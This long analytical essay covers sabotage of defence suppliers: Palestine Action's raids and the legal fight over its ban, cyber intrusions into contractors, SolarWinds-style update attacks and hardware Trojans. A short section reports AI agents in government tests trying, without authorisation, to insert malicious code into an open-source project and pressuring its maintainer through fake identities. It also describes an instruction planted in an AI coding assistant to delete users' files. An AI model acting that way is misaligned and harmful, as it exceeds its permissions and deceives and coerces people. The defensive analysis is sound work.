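Huda Ammori, who co-founded Palestine Action, says its activities "have always been about saving lives by disrupting the Israeli war machine". The Court of Appeal described the campaign as an attempt to close a lawful business by intimidation. Jewish organisations told the Supreme Court that the campaign had spread to Jewish businesses and to areas where Jewish people live, according to UA.News' *Palestine Action challenges ban in UK Supreme Court*, which relays a report in The National. There is little evidence of how the campaign affected Elbit's staff. The judge in the Bristol case heard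 nothing directly from the factory's workers, though he was sure the raid had distressed some of them.

### The Filton raid and its trials

Charlotte Head, Samuel Corner, Leona Kamio and Fatema Zainab Rajwani took part in a raid on Elbit's factory at Filton, on the edge of Bristol, in the early hours of 6 August 2024. They broke in with sledgehammers and damaged equipment for more than 20 minutes, including what they described as highly advanced drones. *Under fire judge live streams ruling in show trial of Filton 25* (2026), a statement by CAGE, a campaign group that supports them, says they dismantled 40 weapons, but the judge gave no such total. The insurance payment did not cover Elbit's extra security and staffing costs.

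People were also hurt. *R v Charlotte Head and others Sentencing Remarks* (Johnson, 2026) describes how three of the four advanced on a security guard who already had a serious head injury and was holding only an umbrella. Corner swung a sledgehammer at the guard and narrowly missed. Corner then struck a police constable, causing a minor injury, and hit Sergeant Kate Evans on the back as she knelt to arrest another activist, fracturing several of her vertebrae. Almost two years later, she had not returned to full operational duties.

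The first trial ended in February 2026 with none of the four convicted. The jury acquitted them all of aggravated burglary, rejecting the claim that they had entered intending to injure anyone with the sledgehammers. It also acquitted Rajwani of violent disorder but could not agree on that charge for the other three, and the prosecution dropped it. The jurors also could not agree on criminal damage, or on whether Corner was guilty of causing grievous bodily harm. Because they reached no verdict on those charges, the prosecution could try them again. By 12 May a second jury had convicted all four of criminal damage and Corner of inflicting grievous bodily harm.

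Mr Justice Johnson sentenced the raiders on 12 June. For the most serious criminal damage, the sentencing guideline suggests 18 months in custody and a normal upper limit of four years, although the legal maximum is ten. Johnson started at five years because they had planned the raid for weeks and wanted to keep the factory out of action for as long as possible. He added two years for the terrorist connection, the trespass and the violence of the break-in, then reduced the total, mainly for their previous good character.

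| Defendant | Custodial term | Extra year on licence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotte Head | 4 years 320 days | Yes | 6 years less 45 days |
| Leona Kamio | 4 years 320 days | Yes | 6 years less 45 days |
| Fatema Zainab Rajwani | 4 years 200 days | Yes | 5 years 8 months less 45 days |
| Samuel Corner | 4 years for the damage, 3 years 8 months for the injury | Yes | 8 years 8 months |

Head received a custodial term of almost five years plus a year on licence, which she will spend under supervision outside prison, so her sentence can fairly be described as either almost five or almost six years. Because of the terrorist connection, the four must serve two-thirds of the custodial term for the damage before the Parole Board considers them for release. For Head, that is about three years and three months, less the time she spent in custody before trial. Corner will serve between a third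 and a half of his ordinary sentence for the injury. All four must also keep the police informed of their personal details for 15 years under terrorist notification requirements.

Later trials had mixed results. In August a jury deliberated for more than 37 hours on eight other people accused over Filton and convicted one of criminal damage. The jurors failed to agree on the other seven, who could face a retrial, although Novara Media ran the triumphant headline *Jury Refuses to Convict Palestine Action Activists* (2026).

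On 3 December another jury convicted eight people of criminal damage and burglary over a June 2024 raid on Instro Precision, an Elbit subsidiary in Kent that makes optical equipment for military surveillance and targeting. The jury also convicted six of them of violent disorder. Prosecutors put the damage at more than £1 million. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Palestine Action*, intruders threw fireworks towards one guard and sprayed another in the face with paint. The eight are awaiting sentence.

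### When property damage counts as terrorism

None of the four Filton defendants faced a terrorism charge, and Palestine Action was legal when they broke in. But a British judge must treat a crime as more serious if it had a terrorist connection. To establish that connection here, the prosecution had to prove that the crime involved serious property damage, was designed to influence a government or intimidate a section of the public, and was committed to advance a political or ideological cause.

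The defence argued that damage should count as "serious" only if it put people at risk. Johnson disagreed, because the Terrorism Act 2000 lists serious damage to property as an alternative to violence, danger to life and risks to public safety. If damage had to endanger people as well, listing it separately would add almost nothing. He accepted that "serious" set a very high threshold in this context, but found that wrecking more than £1 million of equipment met it.

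The defence had more success with its argument about Israel. Prosecutors said the raiders wanted to influence the Israeli government, but Johnson held that limiting a state's military capability is different from influencing its policy. Destroying a drone so that Israel could not use it therefore did not meet the second part of the test.

He found, however, that destroying weapons was only part of a larger aim to shut Elbit down by pressuring the British government and intimidating people who worked for Elbit or firms linked to it. He noted that the raiders had also smashed a disabled toilet, sprayed paint on the walls, worn matching red boiler suits and filmed themselves for social media, none of which kept weapons from Israel. Publicity meant to pressure other companies thus became evidence of a terrorist connection.

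On Johnson's reasoning, the prosecution would find it much harder to prove a terrorist connection if an employee had quietly destroyed the same drones solely to keep them from Israel, even though Elbit would lose just as much. The distinction is defensible if terrorism law is meant to protect workers and governments from coercion, since secret destruction coerces nobody, but it is harder to justify by the harm to Elbit.

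The defence also argued that the earlier acquittals ruled out any finding of intimidation. Johnson replied that violent disorder concerns fear among people at the scene, whereas he was considering the effect on Elbit's wider workforce. His answer is coherent, although he inferred the intention to intimidate from the group's strategy and had no testimony from the workers.

Amnesty International UK's *UK terrorist sentence for Palestine Action activist marks dangerous move* called it completely disproportionate to punish protesters for criminal damage as if they were terrorists. According to Jewish News' *Four Palestine Action activists jailed for Elbit factory raid*, Head's barrister compared the case with that of a man who had vowed to start a "race war", was caught with weapons, and was sentenced without a terrorist finding. The government's independent reviewer of terrorism law, Jonathan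 Hall, has called the property test "clearly very wide". Johnson said that only Parliament can narrow it. His reading of the Act is convincing, so critics have a better case against the Act than against his ruling.

### Why earlier juries acquitted

In January 1996, three women broke into a British Aerospace site at Warton, in Lancashire, and attacked a Hawk jet with hammers. The jet was due to go to Indonesia. They did about £1.5 million of damage, more in real terms than insurers paid out after Filton. A Liverpool jury acquitted them and a fourth woman who had helped plan the break-in. The four had told the jury that Indonesia would use the aircraft in East Timor, where they believed it was committing genocide.

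In August 2006, during Israel's war in Lebanon, protesters occupied the American arms company Raytheon's software development office in Derry, Northern Ireland, and wrecked its computers. A Belfast jury acquitted six of them of criminal damage in 2008. In January 2009, during the Gaza war, activists broke into EDO MBM, a Brighton manufacturer of bomb-release parts for aircraft. They did about £180,000 of damage, and juries acquitted seven people in 2010.

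The defendants in these cases relied on two main defences. One allows a person to use reasonable force to prevent a crime. The other gives a lawful excuse to someone who damages property to protect other property, if they believe that the other property needs immediate protection and that their actions are reasonable. The usual example is a neighbour who breaks down a door to put out a fire. The Brighton defendants argued that they were protecting homes in Gaza from bombs. None of these acquittals set a precedent, because juries give no reasons and their verdicts do not bind later juries.

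*R v Jones* (2006) limited the first defence. Protesters who had damaged equipment at RAF Fairford shortly before the invasion of Iraq said they were trying to prevent a crime of aggression, meaning an unlawful war. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that aggression was a crime in international law but held that the defence did not apply, because Parliament had never made aggression a crime in domestic law. The ruling left open arguments about war crimes, which are offences in domestic law, and this helps explain how the Raytheon and EDO defendants could still win later. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, also stressed that citizens have very little right to use force where they can turn to the police, the courts or Parliament.

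Later rulings restricted other defences. After a Bristol jury acquitted four people who had helped pull down a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2022 that the right to protest does not protect people who cause significant damage. In 2024 it limited a separate defence, that the owner would have consented to the damage if they had known the circumstances. Climate protesters had wanted juries to consider the facts of climate change as part of those circumstances, but the court held that the protesters' political beliefs and reasons for acting did not count.

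As a result, judges can now keep much of a protester's case from the jury. The first Filton jury heard about the defendants' motives because these were relevant to the charge of aggravated burglary. The retrial did not include that charge, and defence lawyers complained that the four defendants could not give evidence about their motives. The second jury may have convicted because it heard less about Gaza, but one pair of trials is weak evidence for this, since any two juries may disagree about the same facts.

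Motive can still matter at sentencing. Lord Hoffmann described an understanding in which protesters act with restraint and accept punishment, and courts take their conscience into account. Johnson applied a similar standard and refused to treat conscience as mitigation in itself, because the Filton raiders had shown no restraint and still said they had acted lawfully. But he added less to their sentences for the terrorist connection because they had partly wanted to save Palestinian civilians and had not intended to injure anyone.

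### The ban on Palestine Action

Proscription lets the government act against a whole organisation, whereas a criminal trial deals only with people who have already committed a crime. It becomes a crime to belong to the organisation or invite support for it, with a maximum sentence of 14 years. Carrying an item that suggests support can lead to six months in prison, as Vilches Arguello (2026) explains in *UK anti-Israel group Palestine Action wins Supreme Court appeal bid*.

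A group of government experts agreed unanimously in March 2025 that the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, could proscribe Palestine Action, about three months before the break-in that people usually associate with the ban. On 20 June activists broke into the air force base at Brize Norton and sprayed paint on two military aircraft. That day Cooper confirmed her decision to ban the group, and the ban took effect on 5 July after votes in both Houses of Parliament. The cost of the damage is uncertain. The Times of Israel gives £7 million, while UA.News, citing The National, gives an earlier estimate of £1.7 million and a possible final figure of £15 million.

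The government based its legal case for the ban on three earlier attacks that it considered terrorism: one on the French arms company Thales's site in Glasgow in 2022, and the raids on Instro and Filton. Ammori asked the High Court to overturn the ban, and in February 2026 the court ruled in her favour on two grounds. The ban remained in force while the government appealed, and on 15 June the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on both grounds.

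| Question | High Court, February 2026 | Court of Appeal, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Could the Home Secretary consider the practical advantages of a ban, such as extra powers to disrupt the group? | No, her own published policy did not allow it | Yes, the policy did not limit her discretion in that way |
| Was the ban a proportionate restriction of free speech and assembly? | No, the group's activities had not yet reached the necessary nature and scale | Yes, given the trend towards more serious attacks and the risk of future ones |

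The second disagreement matters more. Both courts accepted that the ban restricted ordinary people's rights, and the Court of Appeal acknowledged that it might make some afraid to express lawful views. But the Court of Appeal gave more weight than the High Court did to the Home Secretary's judgment about national security, because she had expert advice and answered to Parliament. It also held that the High Court should have considered all of Palestine Action's activities, not only those that amounted to terrorism. In its view, the group operated through covert cells and posed a real risk of injury to the public.

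Ammori's lawyer, Raza Husain, told the Supreme Court that only three of the 385 actions, less than 1 per cent, met the legal definition of terrorism. He also said that Palestine Action was the first of nearly 100 banned organisations to be banned solely for serious damage to property. The percentage is a weak measure of danger, because blocking more gates would lower it without making the group any safer. But the evidence of escalation is thin too. Two of the three attacks took place within two months of each other in 2024, and so few incidents cannot establish a trend on their own. The government's case therefore depends heavily on expert assessments of what the group would have done next.

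The two sides also disagree about whether ordinary criminal law was enough. The Court of Appeal could find no measure less intrusive than the ban that would have hindered the group in the same way. Prosecution was slow, with the Instro raiders convicted almost two and a half years after the break-in. But people accused over Filton had spent up to 18 months in prison by August 2026, according to Novara Media, which kept them from raiding factories during that time. Verfassungsblog's *The Judiciary Exits the Scene* (2026) objects that the ruling removes any meaningful legal limit on banning a group for operational convenience, even if very little of what the group does is terrorism.

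Most of the people arrested under the ban were not involved in any raid. Reuters' *Britain's ban on Palestine Action group to be considered by top court* reported that by late July 2026 police had arrested about 3,000 people for holding signs that supported the group. Defend Our Juries, which organises the protests, put all arrests since the ban at about 4,200 by early November. The Jewish Chronicle's *Palestine Action founder allowed to appeal proscription in Supreme Court* reported that courts postponed more than 2,000 cases that summer until Ammori's appeal was decided.

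In *R (on the application of Ammori) v Secretary of State* (2026), the UK Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether the ban on Palestine Action is compatible with the rights to free expression and assembly. It refused to reopen the argument about the Home Secretary's policy. The court heard the case on 4 and 5 November and had not ruled by 3 December. The United States designated the group a foreign terrorist organisation in August.

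A campaign can continue after the group behind it is banned. A new group, People Against Genocide, says it broke into Ultra Intelligence & Communications, a defence company in Hertfordshire, and damaged equipment there because the company supplies Elbit. If the claim is true, at least some activists are still willing to carry out such raids under another name.

### Did the targeted sites close?

Some companies targeted by protest groups have left their sites. Elbit sold its power electronics business in Oldham to the British firm TT Electronics in early 2022, after repeated attacks on the site. In September 2025, one of Elbit's Bristol sites, separate from its Filton factory, appeared to have closed. Raytheon left Derry in 2010, after a second break-in and years of protest. Campaigners claimed all three as victories.

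It is difficult to tell how much the protests influenced these decisions. A company may sell a business because it has lost a contract or received a good offer. It also has a reason to deny that protesters forced it out, while campaigners have a reason to claim that they did. The strongest evidence would be internal documents about the decision, or a comparison with similar sites that nobody attacked. Some actions clearly failed, since the Warton and Brighton factories kept operating long after the acquittals. Even a sale is an ambiguous result. Elbit's sale of the Oldham business transferred it to a new owner but did not shut it down.

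Small offices seem more vulnerable than large factories. A software office like Raytheon's in Derry has little heavy machinery, so its owner can move the work elsewhere much more easily than British Aerospace could have moved its Warton aircraft plant. Closing such an office may therefore do little to reduce the supply of weapons.

An attack can also harm a customer the activists did not mean to target. In June 2025 activists broke into OIP Land Systems in Tournai, Belgium, and damaged military vehicles that they apparently believed were connected with Israel's war effort. The company belongs to Elbit, but its chief executive said the vehicles were for Ukraine. He reportedly put the damage at about $1 million and expected deliveries to be at least a month late.

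The activists were right that Elbit owned the company, but if the chief executive was telling the truth, the vehicles were going to Ukraine, not Israel. Public records show which companies Elbit owns, but a sales contract that names the buyer of a particular vehicle is usually confidential. On the chief executive's account, the raid kept no weapons from Israel and delayed a delivery to Ukraine. It may still have worked if the activists wanted to make Elbit's business more expensive.

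## Computer intrusions into contractors and their software

Intruders can harm a military customer through its contractor's computers in two ways. In an availability attack, they disable the contractor's network so that it cannot build or ship anything. The chief executive of OIP Land Systems expected the Tournai raid to delay deliveries by at least a month, and in September 2025 hackers stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for longer than that without entering a factory. In an integrity attack, intruders alter software that the contractor then unknowingly delivers through the same channel those customers rely on for repairs.

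### What a stopped network costs

The intrusion at Jaguar Land Rover led to one of the best-documented stoppages at a manufacturer, though it is not a defence case. The company shut down its own systems at the start of September to contain the intrusion and began restarting its factories on 8 October. A car plant uses computers to order parts, send them to the right place on the line and register finished vehicles, so it cannot work for long without those computers even if every machine is intact.

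The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body that estimates the cost of cyber incidents, used a model to estimate that the incident cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Over half the loss fell on the company, and most of the rest on its suppliers and dealers. The company's accounts for the quarter to September recorded £196 million in direct costs, a much narrower measure that excludes lost sales. The British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the supply chain.

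A five-week stoppage at Calder Aerial would cost far less, and in peacetime the army might hardly notice it. In a war that used up Plovers every day, the army could run out. Page (2026) reports a similar concern among Google's researchers, that an attack that reaches only a manufacturer's office computers can still hinder a wartime increase in production. Small suppliers are the most vulnerable because their orders stop while they still have to pay wages and rent.

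### Who is breaking in, and where

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* (February 2026) describes a "relentless barrage" of hacking operations by states and criminals against the defence industry. Russian hackers concentrate on organisations involved with drones because of the war in Ukraine. Elsewhere, attackers often approach employees through their personal email or a fake recruitment process, which the employer's security staff can't see. The Hacker News (2026) lists the groups that Google named and their targets.

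| Attackers | Targets | Usual approach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian groups | Ukrainian drone units, soldiers' phones, defence contractors | Messages and fake software with a military theme |
| Chinese groups | Staff of large aerospace and defence contractors, contractors' login pages, a US research institution | Personal email; routers and similar devices at the edge of a network |
| North Korean groups | South Korean defence, chip and car makers; aerospace and energy firms | Fake job offers; staff hired under false identities |
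| Iranian groups | Aerospace and defence firms in the Middle East and the United States | Fake job offers and recruitment tools |
| Criminals | Manufacturers of all kinds | Extortion |

Some of these operations concerned military AI directly. One Russian group distributed phone malware through a website that imitated a Ukrainian military AI company. Another campaign, active since January 2025, used hundreds of web addresses that imitated defence contractors in Britain, Germany, France and other countries. Its main aim was to steal drones' routes and algorithms, according to El Periódico's *Google alerta del aumento de ciberataques de Rusia y China* (2026). North Korean hackers also targeted European drone makers. Crowell & Moring's *North Korean Threat Actors Target European Drone Makers* describes malware, hidden in job descriptions, that could give the hackers continuing access to technical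 and production data.

China was the most active state by volume in the two years that Google examined. Arms and aerospace companies made up only about 1 per cent of victims in 2025, while suppliers of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military customers, were attacked most often. The 1 per cent figure is not reassuring, because there are few arms companies to begin with and a firm that makes motors for both drones and power tools would probably count as an ordinary manufacturer.

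Luke McNamara, the Google group's deputy chief analyst, says many contractors wrongly assume that attackers are interested only in the largest firms. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, he says ransomware attacks often hit makers of dual-use parts such as drone components, which indirectly harms the defence supply chain. SecurityWeek's *Hacktivists, State Actors, Cybercriminals Target Global Defense Industry, Google Warns* reports that manufacturing has been the sector most targeted by ransomware for several years. In Germany, manufacturers made up 23 per cent of the victims whose data criminals leaked in 2025, according to Google Cloud.

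A criminal who locks the computers at Tarn Mounts may not know that the firm's mounts end up on an army drone. Tarn is attractive because it loses money every day it is closed and has nobody to defend its network. The army's dependence on Tarn makes the damage worse but doesn't affect the criminal's choice. Small dual-use firms are therefore exposed both to criminals who attack manufacturers for money and to states that want to harm the army.

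Google sells security services and learns of intrusions largely through its own customers and investigations. Its findings are good evidence of who is attacking whom, but weaker evidence of how often attacks occur.

### From espionage to sabotage

A spy who wants to copy the Plover's design needs a working account on Calder's network, some knowledge of the network's layout, and a way to get back in. A saboteur needs the same, plus permission to change files, which an administrator's account usually gives.

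McNamara says campaigns against the defence industry often combine theft of research with "staging access in preparation for a future wartime environment". He thinks an important aim is to reduce a country's ability to produce more equipment once a war has begun. Lagonsin (2026), in *State actors target defence suppliers in long game*, summarises similar research by the security company Team Cymru. It describes how the Chinese group Volt Typhoon remained in American critical infrastructure for more than five years before anyone disclosed it. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, spent nine months in a US Army National Guard network and collected network diagrams and administrators' passwords, which would be useful for further spying and for disruption.

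It is difficult to prove whether an intruder meant to steal secrets or prepare for sabotage. In February 2024, American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon was preparing for disruption, partly because it had broken into organisations such as water and power companies, which hold few secrets worth years of effort. That reasoning does not apply to a drone maker, whose designs are worth stealing. The Hacker News reports only that Volt Typhoon examined the public login pages of North American defence contractors, which is consistent with either purpose. No public case shows a state using a computer intrusion to stop a Western arms factory.

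A contractor that finds an intruder should therefore check for changes as well as missing documents. Calder would need to compare its source code, training data and test records with clean copies, which takes much longer than closing an account. If it had no clean copies, it might have to retrain the Plover's model from scratch.

AI may make stolen material more useful for both purposes. A spy with millions of stolen files once needed a large staff to identify the only supplier able to make a particular part. *AI hacking tool used in US aerospace sector intrusion, Google says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Chinese and North Korean hackers are using AI to analyse what they have stolen, impersonate recruiters and spread through networks.

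### SolarWinds and the trusted update

In 2020, corrupted software updates gave Russian spies access to US government networks. SolarWinds, a company in Texas, sold a program called Orion that organisations used to monitor their own networks. The spies broke into the computers that built Orion from its source code and added a backdoor during the build. SolarWinds then signed the altered updates and released them between March and June. Customers who installed them were following the normal advice to keep software up to date.

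Up to 18,000 customers received an altered version of Orion. The intruders went further into only a small number, which the White House later put at nine federal agencies, including the Treasury, the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security, and about 100 companies. Limiting the number of victims probably helped keep the operation secret, since each additional victim might have discovered it. The operation lasted about nine months from the first altered update, until the security company FireEye investigated a theft from its own network in December and traced it to Orion. In April 2021 the American government formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

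The SolarWinds intruders are known only to have spied, but an earlier attack through a software update was destructive. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread through an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and made computers unusable in Ukraine and then at companies around the world. A White House official put the damage at about $10 billion. The American and British governments attributed the attack to the Russian military. Much of the harm fell on firms unconnected to the war in Ukraine, because the malware spread between networks without anyone choosing the victims.

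The American government responded to the SolarWinds intrusion by ordering agencies to disconnect Orion and then by changing how it buys software. An executive order of May 2021 aimed to make suppliers follow secure development practices and list the components in their programs. Agencies later had to get each developer to sign a statement that it followed those practices. The White House budget office withdrew that general requirement in January 2026 and left each agency to decide what evidence it wants. SolarWinds began building its software several times in separate environments and comparing the results.

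### Attacks on AI software

AI developers depend on outside code even more than most programmers do, as Cesarano and Monperrus's count of 11,508 packages in one system suggests. An attacker who corrupts one popular package can reach every developer who installs it. Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* reports that hackers aligned with North Korea corrupted a widely used package, though it was not specific to AI.

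In July 2025 an outsider added an instruction to Amazon Q, an AI assistant for programmers, to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the altered version in an official update. Programmers had installed the tool more than 950,000 times, but not all users would have received the bad version in the few days before Amazon replaced it. Amazon said an error in the added code had stopped the instruction from working and that no customer had lost anything.

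So perhaps several hundred thousand people were exposed, and none are known to have been harmed. The case still matters because the assistant already had permission to delete files, so the attacker only had to instruct it to do so rather than write a destructive program. The Google-owned security company Mandiant (2026) warns that one corrupted data source, model or extension can turn a trusted AI agent into a route through an organisation's network. If Calder's engineers let an assistant edit the Plover's code, anyone who can change the assistant's instructions might be able to change the drone. A downloaded model can also carry a backdoor in its weights, which a search of its code would not find.

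AI models can also start such attacks themselves. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes tests run by the British government's AI Security Institute in which agents made by Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute had not authorised these actions.

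These agents are hard to class as attackers, because nobody behind them intended the damage. The motive makes little difference, however, to the person who maintains a package. A volunteer who checks contributions in the evenings may now have to deal with many plausible requests from software that can submit them around the clock.

### What the technical defences catch

The most common defence is to sign updates. A software maker uses a secret key to produce a signature for each file, and the customer's device uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone changes the file after signing, the check fails. Signing works well against impostors, such as the suspected Russian hackers who disguised phone malware as an update to Kropyva, a combat control system that Ukrainian forces use. A device that accepted only files signed by Kropyva's real developers would have rejected the malware. But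 a signature shows only who released a file, not whether the file was altered before it was signed. SolarWinds itself signed the updates that hackers had altered, so they passed the check.

Reproducible builds address that weakness by letting an independent party compile the same source code and check that the result matches the file the company released. The SolarWinds intruders added their code during the build and left the stored source looking clean, so an independent build would probably have exposed them. It would not have helped with Amazon Q, where the harmful change was in the source code itself and someone had to review and reject it.

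| Defence | Fake Kropyva update | SolarWinds | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed updates | Blocks it, if the device insists on the maker's signature | No protection, because the company signed the altered file | No protection, because Amazon released the update |
| Reproducible build | No protection | Probably reveals the change | No protection, because the change was in the source |
| Component list | No protection | Speeds up the search for affected systems | Speeds up the search for affected systems |
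| Review of every code change | No protection | No protection, because the change came later | Probably reveals the change |

Each of these defences would have failed in at least two of the three cases, so a customer needs several of them. Even all of them together would not fully protect a model, because a training run cannot be reproduced exactly. They also don't cover the chips the software runs on.

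Separating networks limits the harm when other defences fail. Calder could keep the computers that build the Plover's software apart from the ones its staff use for email, so that a stolen email password would not give an attacker access to the build. It could also separate the factory's machines from the office network. The separation is never complete, because orders have to get to the factory and updates have to get out. Jaguar Land Rover's losses show that protecting the machines is not enough if the plant cannot order parts. Calder would need a way to keep working for a few weeks with the office network down, perhaps with printed parts lists and a larger stock of components.

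Routers and firewalls deserve particular attention because they sit between the company and the internet, and security software often does not monitor them. Team Cymru counted more than 14 previously unknown flaws in these devices that attackers exploited in 2025. It recommends monitoring traffic between networks, the service it sells, but the weakness is also one of the four main themes in Google's findings.

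### The American certification scheme

Most of these measures cost money, and a customer cannot easily see whether a supplier has taken them. The US Department of Defense tried to solve this with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), introduced in 2020 and simplified in 2021. Level 2 of the three-level scheme generally applies to firms that handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret and can include technical drawings. Under the original timetable, described in MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*, contractors would assess themselves from November 2025, and many would need a certificate from an independent assessor from 10 November 2026.

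On 13 July 2026 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, suspended the second step before it took effect, as its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) announced. Officials must remove the independent assessments from new tenders and, over time, from existing contracts. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* notes that the orders set no clear date for resuming. According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes by late October.

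Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* explains that contractors handling the sensitive information must still put 110 security controls in place, report their own scores and disclose cyber incidents within 72 hours. A firm that lies about its score can face penalties under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The threat of penalties may deter lying, but it doesn't help when a small firm overestimates its own security. Independent assessors would have been most useful for such firms.

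Cost was the main reason for the suspension. The department had estimated that an independent Level 2 assessment would cost $105,000 to $118,000, according to GovEvents' *Tracking the Rollout of CMMC*. The US Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) welcomed the suspension. Holland & Knight cites SBA figures of more than 100,000 affected small businesses and compliance costs of nearly $600,000 for some firms. The two cost estimates are compatible if the larger one includes the security work as well as the assessment. Assessors were also scarce. GovEvents reports that up to 70,000 contractors might have needed certificates and that there were fewer than 100 assessment organisations, or more than 700 contractors for each organisation if all 70,000 needed one.

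SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of the roughly 1,100 responses to the department's review supported the pause. Contractors who had to pay for certification had an obvious reason to support it. But the department's argument that compliance was driving innovative companies out of defence work is serious. If the only maker of a part stops supplying the military because of paperwork, the army loses the part just as it would if a fire had stopped production.

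The Plover example suggests that whether the security spending is worthwhile depends on the supplier. Suppose Tarn Mounts had to spend £450,000, roughly the highest American figure, on security that lasted three years, or £150,000 a year. In the earlier threat model, altered software and ransom attacks at Tarn caused an average yearly loss of £3.5 million, so the spending would be worthwhile if it prevented more than about 4 per cent of that loss. The same spending would not be worthwhile for a supplier of ordinary screws that Calder could replace in a week, because the expected yearly loss there is perhaps £20,000.

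CMMC instead sets a firm's level mainly by the information the firm handles, which makes sense for preventing espionage. If the Plover were an American drone, Tarn might never see a sensitive army document, because it sells its mounts to a camera company. Tarn could then avoid a Level 2 assessment, even though altered software from Tarn would be the largest threat to the drone.

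## Tampered chips, components and devices

Signed updates and independent builds protect the Plover's software, but they don't check the chip that runs it. A bad chip is also harder to fix, because someone would have to open every drone to replace it, whereas Calder could send a corrected program to the whole fleet in a day. American investigators have found fake chips in military aircraft, and intelligence services have sold rigged devices to governments and to an armed group. Nobody has publicly proved that a saboteur hid a malicious circuit inside a military chip, although engineers have studied that threat for years.

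### Where someone can alter hardware

A chip starts as a set of design files, which engineers assemble partly from blocks of circuitry that other companies sell. A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, manufactures the chip from those files. Other companies package and test the chips, solder them to boards and ship them, and the army's depots later repair the finished machines.

| Stage | Access an attacker needs | What the change reaches | Can the attacker choose the victim? |
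|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's files, or a block of circuitry that the designer buys | Every chip of that design | Hardly, unless the chip has a single customer |
| Fabrication | The foundry's staff or production data | Every chip from the altered run | Poorly |
| Assembly | A packaging plant or board maker | One or more batches | Sometimes, if the plant knows the customer |
| Distribution | A warehouse, carrier or dealer | One shipment | Yes |
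| Repair | A depot or repair contractor | Single machines | Yes, often down to the unit |

An attacker who altered the design of the Plover's commercial processor would also reach millions of phones, and would have to keep the change harmless in all of them for years while any engineer might examine one. An attacker at an army depot would know exactly whose drones they were tampering with, but might only ever handle a few dozen. *LIB-TRAP* (2026) models an attack that begins before a chip is designed. Foundries give their customers libraries of standard cells, small ready-made circuits that designers combine into larger ones. A malicious foundry could alter these cells, and the change would spread to every design that used them.

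Firmware, the basic software stored in a device, is easier to alter late in the supply chain. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, a Cornell University study with Pentagon funding, Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026) consider repair and refurbishment among the most plausible stages for tampering, because technicians there already have good reasons to rewrite firmware.

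In the best-known case of tampering in transit, staff at the US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added surveillance implants and sent it on, according to a 2010 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden. They knew from the delivery address whose equipment it was.

An attacker who owns the seller largely avoids the trade-off between reaching many customers and targeting particular ones, because a seller can know who the customer is before making the goods. The two best-documented state operations, Crypto AG and the exploding pagers, worked this way.

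### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change to a chip or circuit. Engineers describe it by its trigger, the condition that activates it, and its payload, which is what it then does, such as leaking information or causing a fault. A well-chosen trigger is so rare that it never occurs in ordinary tests. Reinstalling the software or retraining the model does not remove a Trojan. Smith and Ingram cite research suggesting that a Trojan in an AI processor could corrupt a model or give it a backdoor. If so, the Plover's model could pass every test on Calder's own computers and still misread pictures in flight.

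The evidence for such attacks comes from laboratories. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest in which four teams, with 23 chip designers in total, tried to harden chip layouts for a modern 7-nanometre process against Trojans, while three specialists tried to insert them. Even the best-defended layouts kept some weaknesses that the attackers could exploit. The contest took place before manufacture, so it shows what a skilled attacker with access to the layout might manage, but not that anyone has done this to a customer.

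The Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *Secure hardware awarded* reports that Max Hoffmann considers hardware Trojans far too expensive and complex for individual hackers but within reach of intelligence agencies. Hoffmann wrote his doctoral dissertation on the subject at Ruhr University Bochum.

No government has published physical evidence of a Trojan in a military system. After Israeli aircraft bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported speculation that a hidden kill switch in commercial chips had disabled Syria's radar, but no proof followed. This lack of evidence is only moderately reassuring, since few buyers look inside their chips and an army that found a Trojan might keep it secret.

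In a report that remains disputed, *Bloomberg Businessweek* said in October 2018 that Chinese operatives had added tiny chips to server boards that subcontractors in China made for Supermicro, an American company. The boards had reportedly reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Bloomberg cited 17 unnamed people and said that one supplier's affected servers were used in Pentagon data centres and the CIA's drone operations.

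Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Apple's and Amazon's accounts, and an investigations firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer version in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected. An attack on the scale Bloomberg described should have left many altered boards, yet nobody has shown one in public. Such an attack is technically possible, but without a board the story should not be counted as a documented case.

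### Crypto AG

For decades, governments bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG to keep their messages secret. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. A Washington Post investigation, published in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*, describes how the two agencies bought Crypto in 1970 for about $5.75 million and hid their ownership through a Liechtenstein law firm. Crypto sold to more than 120 countries.

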